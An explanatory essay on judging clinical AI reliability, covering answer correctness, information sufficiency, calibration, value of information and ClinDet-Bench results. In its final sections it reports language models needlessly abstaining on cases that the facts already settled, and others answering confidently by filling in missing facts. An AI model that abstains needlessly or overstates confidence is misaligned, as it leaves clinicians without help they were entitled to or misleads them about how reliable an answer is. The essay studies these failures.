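# Information Completeness and Answer Correctness in Judging the Reliability of Clinical AI

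## What do "correct", "complete" and "sufficient" mean for a medical AI's answer?

Clinical AI is software that helps with medical decisions, for example by suggesting a diagnosis or telling a patient how soon to see a doctor. Much of it now runs on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and reply in ordinary prose. Developers usually test such a system on cases whose answers doctors already know, and count how many it gets right. This count doesn't measure how much information the system had about the patient when it answered. A system can name the right disease without enough facts to distinguish it from others, or name the wrong one despite having a full set of test results.

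*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two versions of an invented consultation. A patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. In the first version, the AI immediately diagnoses appendicitis, with a confidence of 98 out of 100, and calls for surgery. The patient then mentions watery diarrhoea, about five times a day. The AI replies that appendicitis doesn't cause diarrhoea and changes its diagnosis to a urinary tract infection, with a confidence of 95.

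In the second version, the AI asks about diarrhoea before giving a diagnosis, and its confidence after the answer is 60. It then asks whether anyone else has been sick, and the patient says his wife and daughter both fell ill after the family had lunch at the same restaurant. The AI names acute gastroenteritis, an inflammation of the gut that contaminated food can cause, only after this second answer, with a confidence of 90.

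The first AI is also medically wrong, because appendicitis can come with diarrhoea. Yokoyama and Mamada (2026), in *Diarrhea as a Diagnostic Challenge in Pediatric Appendicitis*, found diarrhoea in 21 of 122 children (17.2%) with appendicitis at one Japanese hospital. Most of those children were referred there, so the share may be different elsewhere. Diarrhoea alone therefore doesn't settle this patient's diagnosis, which also depends heavily on the shared lunch.

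### Four terms

*Answer correctness* is whether the AI's answer matches the reference answer, usually the final diagnosis. If the reference answer here is acute gastroenteritis, both of the first AI's diagnoses are wrong. Deciding whether an answer matches can take some judgement, for example if the AI says "food poisoning". Multiple-choice exams avoid this difficulty, but free-text answers need a grader, which may be a doctor or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers).

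An *evidence state* is the set of facts about a patient available to the AI at a given moment. The term comes from *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026), which represents it as the question paired with whichever part of the evidence the model has seen so far. In the second consultation, the AI passes through three evidence states. It starts with three symptoms, then learns about the diarrhoea, and then about the sick relatives. The illness and the reference answer stay the same throughout, but how much the AI can justifiably conclude changes.

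*Information completeness* is how much of the relevant patient information the AI was given. Ren and colleagues vary it by revealing 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a case. They call these steps a gradient of "information sufficiency", but the share of a case revealed is completeness in the sense used here.

*Information sufficiency* means having enough information to support a particular decision, even if some is missing. The decision has to be named, because the same facts can be enough for one decision and too few for another. Yokoyama and Mamada also surveyed Japanese physicians who see children as outpatients. One question described a five-year-old with fever, vomiting, diarrhoea, pain in the lower right abdomen and raised inflammatory markers, in a clinic with no immediate ultrasound. Of 1,104 respondents, 90% said they would refer the child at once. The diagnosis was still uncertain,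 but most of the physicians considered the facts enough to justify a referral, at least in a hypothetical case.

Researchers have defined sufficient information in at least two ways, and the definitions conflict. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) defines information as sufficient when nothing still missing could change the conclusion. This is a strict yes-or-no test, and it doesn't depend on how many facts are already known. Even the better of the two stomach-pain consultations would probably fail it as a diagnosis, because nobody has examined the patient, and tenderness in the lower right abdomen could make appendicitis a possibility again.

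Li and colleagues treat sufficiency as a matter of degree. They draw several answers from a model in the same evidence state and use the share that is correct as the score. If seven answers in ten are right, the state scores 0.7. The score depends on both the facts and the model, so the same facts may be sufficient for a strong model but not for a weak one. However, a model that answers "gastroenteritis" for every stomach ache will score perfectly on any patient who has gastroenteritis, however little information the patient has given. This luck averages out only across many patients with the same symptoms but different illnesses.

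An answer can be correct or incorrect whether or not the information behind it is sufficient, which gives four cases. The table shows them for the stomach-pain patient. The reference answer is gastroenteritis, and the diarrhoea and the shared lunch are assumed to be enough information to name the most likely diagnosis.

| | Sufficient information | Insufficient information |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Told of the diarrhoea and the sick relatives, the AI says gastroenteritis | Told only of pain, nausea and fever, the AI says gastroenteritis |
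| Wrong answer | Told of the diarrhoea and the sick relatives, the AI says urinary tract infection | Told only of pain, nausea and fever, the AI says appendicitis |

Both entries in the right-hand column are *unsupported answers*, meaning definite answers given without sufficient information, whether or not they prove right. They reflect a habit that clinicians already call premature closure, which is settling on a conclusion before having enough information. Ren and colleagues give an example of the upper entry. A patient mentions stomach pain and fever, and the model correctly says food poisoning. The same symptoms would also have fitted appendicitis or a urinary tract infection.

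The two wrong answers count the same in an accuracy figure, but they need different fixes. An AI that has all the facts and still says urinary tract infection reasons badly, while one that jumps to appendicitis has first of all failed to ask enough questions. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a test in which models interview simulated patients, tries to separate these failures by picking out the 190 encounters in which the dialogue had produced enough information for later decisions. Every model's diagnostic score was 0.15 to 0.28 points higher on those encounters than on the full set. Some of that rise may come from easier patients, since simple cases probably take fewer questions. Even with enough information, the models' scores ranged from 3.01 to 3.81.

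### Confidence and how to score it

*Confidence* is a number the system attaches to an answer, or to its chance of answering correctly. The 98 for appendicitis is confidence in an answer already given. Li and colleagues want the model to give a number before it names any disease. For example, it might put its chance of diagnosing this patient correctly at 40%, and so ask another question.

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, a calibrated system gets about 80 right. Nobody can tell from a single consultation whether a system is calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated one gets about two of every hundred answers wrong when it is 98% confident.

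*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Suppose a system gives two right answers with 90% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones with 70% and 20%. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

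A system can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence scores can't help decide which patient needs another question. Halving every confidence score in a well-calibrated system leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes its calibration poor.

The *Brier score* reflects both kinds of fault. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A wrong diagnosis of appendicitis at 98% confidence scores 0.98 squared, or about 0.96, while a correct diagnosis of gastroenteritis at 90% scores 0.1 squared, or 0.01. A useful reference point is 0.25, the score of a system that always gives 50% confidence.

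*Abstention* is declining to give an answer, with or without a request for more information. The simplest method is a confidence threshold. If the system with the four answers above answers only when its confidence is at least 80%, it gives the correct answer it holds at 90% and withholds the other three, which are two errors and one correct answer. Li and colleagues point out that such a rule works only if the confidence is already calibrated.

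Abstention is easiest to recognise in a multiple-choice test, where one option can be "not enough information". In free text, an assistant may hedge, ask a question or give advice that depends on a fact it doesn't have. For this reason, Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, uses "appropriate response to missing information" rather than "abstention" for open conversation.

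### MedQA, HealthBench and the missing facts

Research in this field often uses two test sets, MedQA and HealthBench. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of health conversations. Graders mark the model's reply in each conversation against a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation.

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents MedQA, a set of questions from exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, each with four options and one right answer. The best method tested in the paper got 36.7% of the English test questions right. Language models have since scored close to the maximum on this kind of exam.

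In a sample of 100 of the US questions, 98 described a patient. One describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination, and the task is to name the most likely cause, which is chlamydia. The text gives his sexual history, temperature, blood pressure, physical examination, urinalysis, microscopy and a negative urine culture. It also reports that "when asked about recent travel", he admitted to unprotected sex with someone he had just met. Someone has therefore already thought to ask the important question and recorded the answer.

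A high exam score therefore reveals little about how a model handles missing facts. The examiner has chosen the details so that one option comes out best, so nearly every question supplies enough information and belongs in the left-hand column of the table. A model that never checks whether it has enough information loses no marks on these questions. Their accuracy scores also can't show whether a model's confidence falls when facts are missing, as *When Confidence Fails* (2026) notes. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) adds that a correct diagnosis may be partly due to an "unrealistic information advantage". The limit comes more from the exam format than from the cases, which can be adapted. Li and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both reuse MedQA patients but remove the answer options and withhold parts of the story.

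HealthBench comes closer to the problem. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria, the work of 262 physicians from 60 countries. One of HealthBench's seven themes is noticing that key information is missing and asking for it, and another is hedging properly when information is incomplete. It also grades "completeness", meaning whether the reply contains everything the user needs to know. A reply can be complete in that sense even if it is based on very little information about the patient.

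Exam-style scores can fall sharply when a model isn't given a tidy case description. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when given the full case in a single doctor-written prompt, but the figure was 34% in conversations with real users.

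Missing facts cannot explain all of that fall. In Raman and colleagues' breakdown, replacing the doctors' prompts with patient-written ones lowers accuracy to 83%, and moving from a single message to a conversation lowers it further to 64%. They attribute the remaining 30 points to factors outside the conversation, such as whether people act on what the model tells them. They warn that the split depends on the order of the changes and may not carry over to other settings. Still, roughly half of the fall has to do with what reaches the model and how, and a test that supplies every fact at the start cannot detect it.

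### Judging the answer or the information behind it

Medical researchers have debated a similar question about doctors. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists five definitions of diagnostic error or of a diagnostic safety event. One of the earliest definitions judges a diagnosis in hindsight, using more definitive information that emerged later. Two others depend on whether someone missed an opportunity, given the evidence available at the time. If a doctor reasonably diagnoses gastroenteritis before a patient's appendicitis shows any signs, that is an error under the hindsight definition but arguably not under the other two.

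All five start from a diagnosis that was wrong, late, missed or never passed on to the patient. None of them covers the case in the upper right of the table, where a doctor names the right disease based on far too little information.

Researchers disagree about how to judge the reliability of a medical AI. Ren and colleagues hold that confidence in a diagnosis should reflect both its accuracy and the completeness of the patient's information, so a correct guess from two symptoms should not earn a high score. Li and colleagues also want confidence to change with the evidence, but they value evidence by how often it leads the model to the correct answer, so correctness is their final standard. Whether we should judge reliability by the answer, by the information behind it, or by both depends largely on whether insufficient information is a fault in itself or matters only because it produces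 wrong answers over enough patients.

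## Why is a correct answer not proof that the advice was reliable?

Suppose 100 people consult an AI about stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and it asks them nothing further. Sixty have gastroenteritis, 25 have appendicitis and 15 have something else. If the AI tells all of them they have gastroenteritis, it is right 60 times. Someone who checks one of those 60 cases will find a correct diagnosis and may well conclude that the advice was good, even though the AI gave the same advice, on the same facts, to the 25 people with appendicitis, who needed a surgeon.

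The numbers are only illustrative, but they show the main reason to judge the information separately from the answer. Whether the AI was right in a given case depended on which patient it happened to see. It will keep diagnosing from three symptoms, but being lucky with one patient doesn't make it more likely to be right about the next.

The doctor also may not learn in time whether the AI's answer was correct. A doctor who reads the advice has to decide now whether to operate, order a test or send the patient home, but the correct diagnosis may arrive days later in a pathologist's report, or never. Li and colleagues face the same problem with their measure of sufficiency, the share of a model's answers that are correct in a given evidence state. Computing that share requires the reference answer, so they use it to train the model and not at the moment of decision. At that moment, the doctor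 can see the list of facts the AI had and whatever confidence it reported.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People also judge a decision differently once they know its result, even when they learn nothing new about the decision from it. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead.

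The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The physician had the same information in both versions, and the students knew all of it. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight of their 20 students whether outcomes should count when judging a decision, and seven said they shouldn't. Those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that succeeded. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had favoured the successes on average. Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found the same effect.

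The same bias could easily affect someone who grades an AI's answer with the reference diagnosis in view. But Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which outcomes are relevant to judging a decision. First, a bad outcome is fair evidence against a decision if we don't know what the decision-maker knew. This usually doesn't apply to an AI, because a grader can read exactly what it received. Second, outcomes over a series of similar decisions can correct our beliefs about the probabilities. An accuracy figure over thousands of patients is this kind of evidence, and lucky guesses largely average out over that many cases. Measuring accuracy is therefore still justified, even though outcome bias is a reason not to praise a single correct answer.

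### What a calibrated probability already includes

None of these arguments shows that completeness needs its own score. The doctor can also see a confidence figure before the outcome. If it's calibrated, it reflects how often the diagnosis is right across all patients with the same known facts, lucky and unlucky, so it already accounts for the missing facts. In the opening example, a calibrated AI would report 60% for gastroenteritis, because that is how often the diagnosis is right when only those three symptoms are known. The figure is 60% and not 95% because of the questions the AI didn't ask.

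This objection is partly right, as an example with two patients shows. Anna and Ben each have a 70% chance of appendicitis, and for simplicity we assume that the only alternative is gastroenteritis. Anna has already had every available test, with mixed results. Ben can still have a scan that comes back positive for 95% of people who have appendicitis (its sensitivity) and negative for 95% of people who don't (its specificity).

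Of 1,000 patients like Ben, 700 have appendicitis, and the scan is positive for 665 of them (95% of 700). The other 300 don't have it, and the scan is wrongly positive for 15 of them (5% of 300).

| | Appendicitis | Gastroenteritis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 665 | 15 | 680 |
| Negative scan | 35 | 285 | 320 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

If Ben's scan is positive, his chance of appendicitis rises to 665 out of 680, or about 98%. If it's negative, the chance falls to 35 out of 320, or about 11%. Without the scan, an AI's best answer is appendicitis, which is right 70% of the time. With the scan, the AI can answer appendicitis after a positive result and gastroenteritis after a negative one, which is right for 665 + 285 = 950 of 1,000 patients, or 95%.

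Ben's 70% chance of appendicitis already accounts for the missing scan. The scan has a 68% chance of raising the figure to 98% and a 32% chance of lowering it to 11%, and the weighted average is 70%. If the AI cut the figure to 50% because he hasn't had the scan, it would be measurably wrong, since 70 of every 100 patients like him have appendicitis.

So the objection defeats the version of the information criterion in which missing facts lower a probability. It's less clear that it defeats Ren and colleagues' proposal that confidence should account for both accuracy and completeness. They test confidence scores by AUROC and by correlation with accuracy, and neither test requires that a score of 70 mean a 70% chance of being correct. Such a score can still rank answers usefully, but it will mislead a doctor who reads it as a probability.

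Despite this objection, Anna's and Ben's cases still differ. A scan may be the sensible next step for Ben, but there is no scan left to order for Anna. An AI that reports "appendicitis, 70%" for both says nothing false, but it omits the difference that matters most to their doctor.

### Keynes and the weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes described this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). In his account, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between the evidence for it and the evidence against it. He called the total amount of relevant evidence the *weight* of the argument. A new relevant fact may raise or lower the probability, or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight, because "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

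He illustrates this with a ball drawn from one of two urns. The first holds equal numbers of black and white balls. The second holds them in unknown proportions, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but the argument for that figure has more weight when we know the urn's contents. Anna's 70% likewise has more weight than Ben's.

Keynes then denies that a probability based on more evidence is more likely to be right. Each probability states the relation between a conclusion and a particular body of evidence, and it can do this correctly however little evidence there is. On this point he agrees with the objection. Ben's 70% is no worse an estimate than Anna's, and there is no hidden "true" probability to measure it against, only the fact that he does or doesn't have appendicitis.

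He was much less sure whether weight should affect decisions. At one point he says it's hard to think of a clear example in which it should. Later in the book he concludes that the "degree of completeness of the information" behind a probability does seem relevant to practical choices, though he finds the question highly perplexing. He also considers the advice to collect all the information we can, and points out that at some stage more of it isn't worth the trouble, but he knows of no principle for deciding when.

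The case of Anna and Ben suggests a partial answer. Suppose the scanner breaks down and can't be repaired in time. Ben's 70% still has less weight than Anna's, but his doctor now faces the same choice as hers, whether to operate at 70%. The lower weight mattered only while the doctor could still get more evidence. The decision therefore depends less on how much evidence Ben has than on what he could gain from the evidence he can still get.

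### When a test is worth doing

Decision theorists call that gain the value of information. It is the expected outcome of choosing after the test minus the expected outcome of choosing now. If every possible test result would lead to the same choice, the value is zero, even if the doctor would find the result interesting.

For Ben, the scan's value depends on how harmful the two possible mistakes are. Suppose first that an unnecessary operation and a missed appendicitis are equally harmful. Operating on all 1,000 patients like Ben produces 300 unnecessary operations. Scanning them and acting on the result produces 15 unnecessary operations and 35 missed cases, or 50 mistakes. The scan prevents 250 mistakes per 1,000 patients, so it's worth doing unless its own cost or risk is equivalent to more than a quarter of a mistake per patient.

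Now suppose that missing a case is nine times as harmful as operating needlessly. Operating on everyone still causes 300 units of harm. Scanning and following the result causes 330, with 15 from unnecessary operations and 35 × 9 = 315 from missed cases. The doctor therefore does less harm by skipping the scan and operating on everyone. Even after a negative scan, Ben would have an 11% chance of appendicitis, which is enough to justify surgery when a missed case is this harmful.

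The scan raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 70% to 95% in both versions, but in the second version it doesn't improve the treatment decision. The stakes are made up, and real surgeons have other options, such as watching the patient for some hours. Still, the example shows that a missing fact's value for diagnosis can be very different from its value for treating the patient well.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, turned this reasoning into a rule with two cut-offs for the probability of disease. A doctor should test only when the probability lies between them. Below the lower cut-off, the *testing threshold*, the disease is so unlikely that the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the *test-treatment threshold*, it's so likely that the doctor should treat without testing.

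de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas. Let H be the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease, and B the benefit of treating someone who does. With no test available, the doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the treatment threshold:

- treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

If there is a test with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, that single threshold splits into two:

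- testing threshold = (1 − Sp)H / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B]
- test-treatment threshold = Sp × H / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B]

With equal stakes, H and B are the same and the treatment threshold is 50%. For Ben's scan, the testing threshold is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), or 5%, and the test-treatment threshold is 95%. Ben's probability of 70% is well inside the range for scanning. If a missed case is nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment, B is 9H and the treatment threshold drops to 10%. The doctor should then scan only if the probability is between about 0.6% and 68%, and Ben's is just above that range. These formulas leave out the cost and risk of the test. Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds include the risk, which narrows the range for testing.

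The range can differ widely between patients with the same disease. de Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study in which participants read invented cases of people with HIV and possible tuberculosis (TB), and chose whether to test, treat or do neither. Their choices implied treating a stable hospital patient without a test only if the probability of TB was above 97%. For an unstable patient, whose condition might not allow any delay, the threshold was 23%. At a 50% chance of TB, then, the doctor knows enough to start treating the unstable patient at once but should test the stable one first, even though the probability and the test are the same for both.

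### How calibration can ignore the evidence

The objection relies on a probability that is conditional on the patient's facts. Researchers usually measure calibration in a weaker way, comparing confidence with accuracy only on average, so a system can be well calibrated by that measure without responding to those facts at all.

In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a two-day-old boy has green vomit and a swollen belly, and hasn't passed any stool since birth. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Li and colleagues asked a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, for ten answers with each of several sets of evidence. With the history alone, two of the ten were correct. Adding either the physical examination or an X-ray raised this to four. With the X-ray and a biopsy, which showed that the nerve cells were missing, all ten were correct.

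Suppose a system reports 60% confidence both with the history alone and with the biopsy. Its average success over the two states is (20% + 100%) / 2 = 60%, so it's perfectly calibrated on these two states. But its confidence is useless for deciding whether to do a biopsy, because it is three times too high beforehand, much too low afterwards, and doesn't change when the biopsy result is added.

Li and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, called evidence sensitivity. When the evidence changes, confidence should change by as much as the chance of success does. In this example, confidence should rise by 80 points, but it doesn't change.

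They also prove that the total error, the mean squared difference between confidence and the true chance of success, always splits into two parts that match these ideas. The part *between problems* is the squared difference between the system's average confidence and average success for each patient, averaged over patients. It measures how well the system's confidence reflects the difficulty of each patient's case. The part *within problems* compares evidence states of the same patient. For each pair of states, the change in success is subtracted from the change in confidence, and the result is squared. The error within that problem is half the average of these squares over all ordered pairs of states.

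For the imaginary system, the calculation is short:

- *Between problems:* average confidence is 0.6 and average success is 0.6, so the error is 0.
- *Within problems:* there are four ordered pairs of states. Two of them pair a state with itself and contribute 0. The other two go from history to biopsy and back, each with a gap of 0.8, which gives 0.64 when squared. The average is (0 + 0 + 0.64 + 0.64) / 4 = 0.32, and half of that is 0.16.

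A direct check gives the same total, since confidence is off by 0.4 in both states and 0.4 squared is 0.16. All of the error is within the problem, where average calibration can't detect it. Replacing 60% with another constant wouldn't reduce it, because the within-problem part stays at 0.16 for any system that gives both states the same confidence.

The real model did worse. Li and colleagues measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to answering immediately rather than seeking more information. This was 96% with the history alone and nearly 100% with the X-ray and biopsy. Applying their formula to these two states gives an error of about 0.14 between problems and another 0.14 within. Subtracting 38 points from both figures, to 58% and 62%, would correct the average and eliminate the between-problem error. The within-problem error would still be 0.14, because correcting a system's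 general overconfidence doesn't make its confidence reflect which facts matter.

AUROC can miss the fault too. For example, a test might add an easier patient whose disease the system names correctly 90% of the time from the history and 100% of the time after testing, with a reported confidence of 95% in both states. The system's confidence still doesn't change with new evidence about either patient. But its right answers tend to come from the easy patient, where its confidence is high, and its wrong ones from the baby. If ties count as half, its AUROC over the four states is about 0.75, which would look respectable in a results table. The Brier score includes the within-problem error but mixes it with everything else it measures. To find this fault, a tester has to show the system the same patient with different facts. Li and colleagues do that and also train models on such states with a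 method they call SuffiCE.

Even a perfectly evidence-sensitive system can't distinguish Anna's case from Ben's by its confidence alone. It would report 70% for both, because a diagnosis of appendicitis has a 70% chance of being right for each. If it seeks more information whenever its confidence is below 80%, it will ask for a scan for Ben, which may be sensible, and another test for Anna, even though no further test exists. Similarly, an accurate confidence of 20% for the baby wouldn't be enough to show that the doctor should order a biopsy rather than some other test. To recommend a particular test, the system has to predict, before anyone knows the results, how much each possible test would help.

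### Is completeness a second standard or a stand-in?

A defender of probabilities can fairly reply that the 70% is only part of the model. A full probability model covers every combination of disease and test result, so it can be used to work out what each remaining test would probably show, how the diagnosis would change, and whether the change would affect treatment. The calculation for Ben did this using only his 70% and the accuracy of the scan. If the harms of the possible mistakes are included, the calculation can also show when to stop testing, at least in principle. The model has no measure of completeness. Instead, it weights a missing fact by how much that fact could be expected to improve the decision.

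On this view, completeness is a useful proxy because records with large gaps often lack something that would change the decision, but it isn't a goal in itself.

Another of Baron and Hershey's cases shows what can go wrong when people treat complete information as a goal. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers, but it would also be positive for 20% of women without cancer. Of 1,000 such women, 50 have cancer and 40 of them test positive, as do 190 of the 950 without it. Even after a positive X-ray, the chance of cancer is only 40 out of 230, or 17%. Neither result would lead to immediate treatment, and the X-ray has its own cost and danger, so the physician shouldn't order it.

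Most of the 41 students in that experiment seem to have felt otherwise. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave physicians who ordered the X-ray an average of 16.8 when the woman turned out to have no cancer and 11.2 when she did. Physicians who skipped it averaged −1.0 and −9.3, respectively. A score that rewards an AI for the completeness of its information would repeat this mistake and encourage the AI to order tests that can't help anyone.

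The reply is convincing in theory, but it assumes that the system's probabilities can be trusted, and the model that reported 96% for the baby from the history alone had clearly not accounted for the missing biopsy. Outsiders often can't check whether a model's probabilities are reliable. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, looked through the technical reports for major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. A doctor who notices that the AI never asked about diarrhoea has a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the AI's own numbers. That is probably the best argument for checking completeness, even as a proxy.

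The harms are also hard to agree on. De Rooij and colleagues compare two ways of finding the treatment threshold for TB. In a Rwandan study, 28 health professionals put it at 52.5% by intuition, while calculations from the harms and benefits gave 2.7% to 11.9%. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, 242 professionals put it at 25%, while the calculations gave 2.0% to 5.9%. This may be because clinicians feel worse about a death from unnecessary treatment than about a death from untreated disease. People who agree about the probability of TB could therefore still disagree about whether they know enough to treat it.

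In a November 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues propose keeping the two questions apart. They apply this to premature closure by setting two targets for the AI. Its confidence in a diagnosis should match how often the diagnosis is correct, and its choice to answer, ask a question, abstain or pass the case to someone else should follow the expected benefit of each option. An AI can meet one target and miss the other. For example, it may accurately report low confidence but still give a diagnosis because its training favoured responding over asking. Better calibration wouldn't fix that, so they recommend testing both, using pairs of cases where one version has enough information and the other doesn't.

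They leave the decision thresholds to the developers who deploy a model, who should set them according to the consequences of errors, abstention and human review. If a missed appendicitis and a needless operation were equally bad, an AI that met both targets would report 70% for both Anna and Ben, and recommend surgery for her and a scan for him. If the missed appendicitis were nine times as bad, the AI would still report 70% for both, but it would recommend surgery for both.

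## When is an incomplete record still enough for a decision?

We needed probabilities and a view of the harms to tell whether Ben's missing scan mattered. Some clinical decisions need neither because they follow a scoring system, which gives points for particular findings and puts the patient in a category once the total reaches a threshold. Anyone who knows the points can work out exactly whether the missing facts matter.

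Doctors use one such system, CHADS2, to judge the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common type of irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). A total of two or more means high risk.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, use scores like this to define *determinability*, which is whether the known facts already settle the decision. The test is to find the lowest total the patient could have, by giving every unknown item its fewest points, and then the highest, by giving every unknown item its most:

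- If the lowest total reaches the threshold, the patient meets the criterion, whatever the missing facts are.
- If the highest total is below the threshold, the patient doesn't meet it.
- If the lowest total is below the threshold and the highest reaches it, the answer depends on the missing facts.

Here is the rule applied to three invented patients with atrial fibrillation.

| Patient | Known | Unknown | Possible totals | High risk? |
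|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Earlier stroke | Heart failure, blood pressure, age, diabetes | 2 to 6 | Yes |
| David | No heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes or stroke | Age | 0 to 1 | No |
| Emma | High blood pressure; under 75, no heart failure or stroke | Diabetes | 1 to 2 | Can't tell |

Carla's record is enough for a decision with only one of the five facts, while Emma's has four and isn't enough. David's record also has four, but it is enough because his missing fact can't change the decision. No minimum percentage of completeness would sort these three records correctly, because any minimum low enough to accept Carla's would also accept Emma's.

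Whether a fact matters also depends on the other facts. If Emma had normal blood pressure, her total would be 0 or 1, and her doctor wouldn't need to know whether she has diabetes, at least for this score.

### How language models did on ClinDet-Bench

Watanabe and colleagues built their test from 16 scoring systems, including scores for pneumonia, sepsis and appendicitis. A physician wrote 94 short case descriptions. Of these, 32 gave every item, 30 left items out but still gave enough information to determine the answer, and 32 did not give enough to determine it.

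One set begins with a 65-year-old man who has had high blood pressure and a stroke but no diabetes or heart failure. He scores 3 points. The next version mentions only his age and the stroke, so his total is between 2 and 5 and he is still at high risk. The paper gives this range as 3 to 5, but the error doesn't change his risk category. The last version also leaves out the stroke, so his total could be anything from 0 to 5.

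The researchers tested eight language models. They first asked each model to explain the scoring systems, then tested it only on the ones it had explained correctly, so that its mistakes couldn't be due to not knowing the rules. For each case, the model answered "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". The researchers tried three prompts. The base prompt asked only for a judgement, and another also included an instruction to think step by step. The third, the "safe" prompt, added a warning that mistakes would have terrible consequences and an instruction to choose "unable to determine" if unsure.

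With complete facts, every model was right at least 93% of the time under every prompt. The models did much worse on the undeterminable cases. With the base prompt, GPT-5.2 got only 3 of 28 (11%) right, and the other seven models scored between 32% and 64%. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 got 57% right.

The physician also classified the 125 wrong answers that the models gave when reasoning step by step. In 102 of them, the model had filled in a plausible value for something missing from the case. One case concerned a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis. The Glasgow-Imrie score has eight items, and a total of 3 or more indicates severe disease. Four items were known and scored 0, and the other four were missing blood results, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro listed the four missing results and noted that three of them would have to be abnormal for a total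 of 3. It then answered "not met" because the known findings were all negative.

Another 18 errors came from assuming that any missing information could change the answer. Some were needless abstentions, and others chose the more severe category as a precaution. In one case, a newborn already had 7 points on the Apgar score, which rates a baby's condition at birth and counts 7 or more as normal. The muscle tone rating was missing, but it could only add points. GPT-5.2 still answered that it couldn't tell.

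Gemini's reasoning about the man with pancreatitis is plausible. Three abnormal results out of four may well be unlikely in someone whose other findings are reassuring, and a doctor who had to act at once might reasonably treat the disease as mild for now. Under the rule, an unlikely combination of missing facts blocks a conclusion just as a likely one does, so the rule can require more certainty than Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds would. But Gemini answered only "not met", and a doctor couldn't tell from this that the answer depended on four unreported blood tests.

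### Premature answers and needless abstention

A model could avoid every premature answer by always choosing "unable to determine", but it would then get every determinable case wrong. Watanabe and colleagues compared the 24 combinations of model and prompt and found that those that did better on undeterminable cases tended to do worse on incomplete but determinable ones, with a moderate correlation of −0.45. They conclude that reducing premature judgements "inevitably" increases unnecessary abstention.

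Their own figures don't support "inevitably". The table shows how accuracy changed between the base prompt and the safe prompt.

| Model | Incomplete but determinable | Undeterminable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 85% | 11% → 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% → 97% | 34% → 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% → 86% | 57% → 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% → 100% | 43% → 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% → 93% | 57% → 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% → 62% | 64% → 86% |
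| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% → 89% | 32% → 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% → 72% | 62% → 69% |

Six of the eight models improved on the undeterminable cases without getting worse on the determinable ones. The other two, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, became more cautious but did worse on the determinable cases. The trade-off between the two kinds of cases therefore seems to appear mostly when comparing different models, some of which abstain more readily than others. Each percentage is based on 21 to 32 cases, so small differences mean little.

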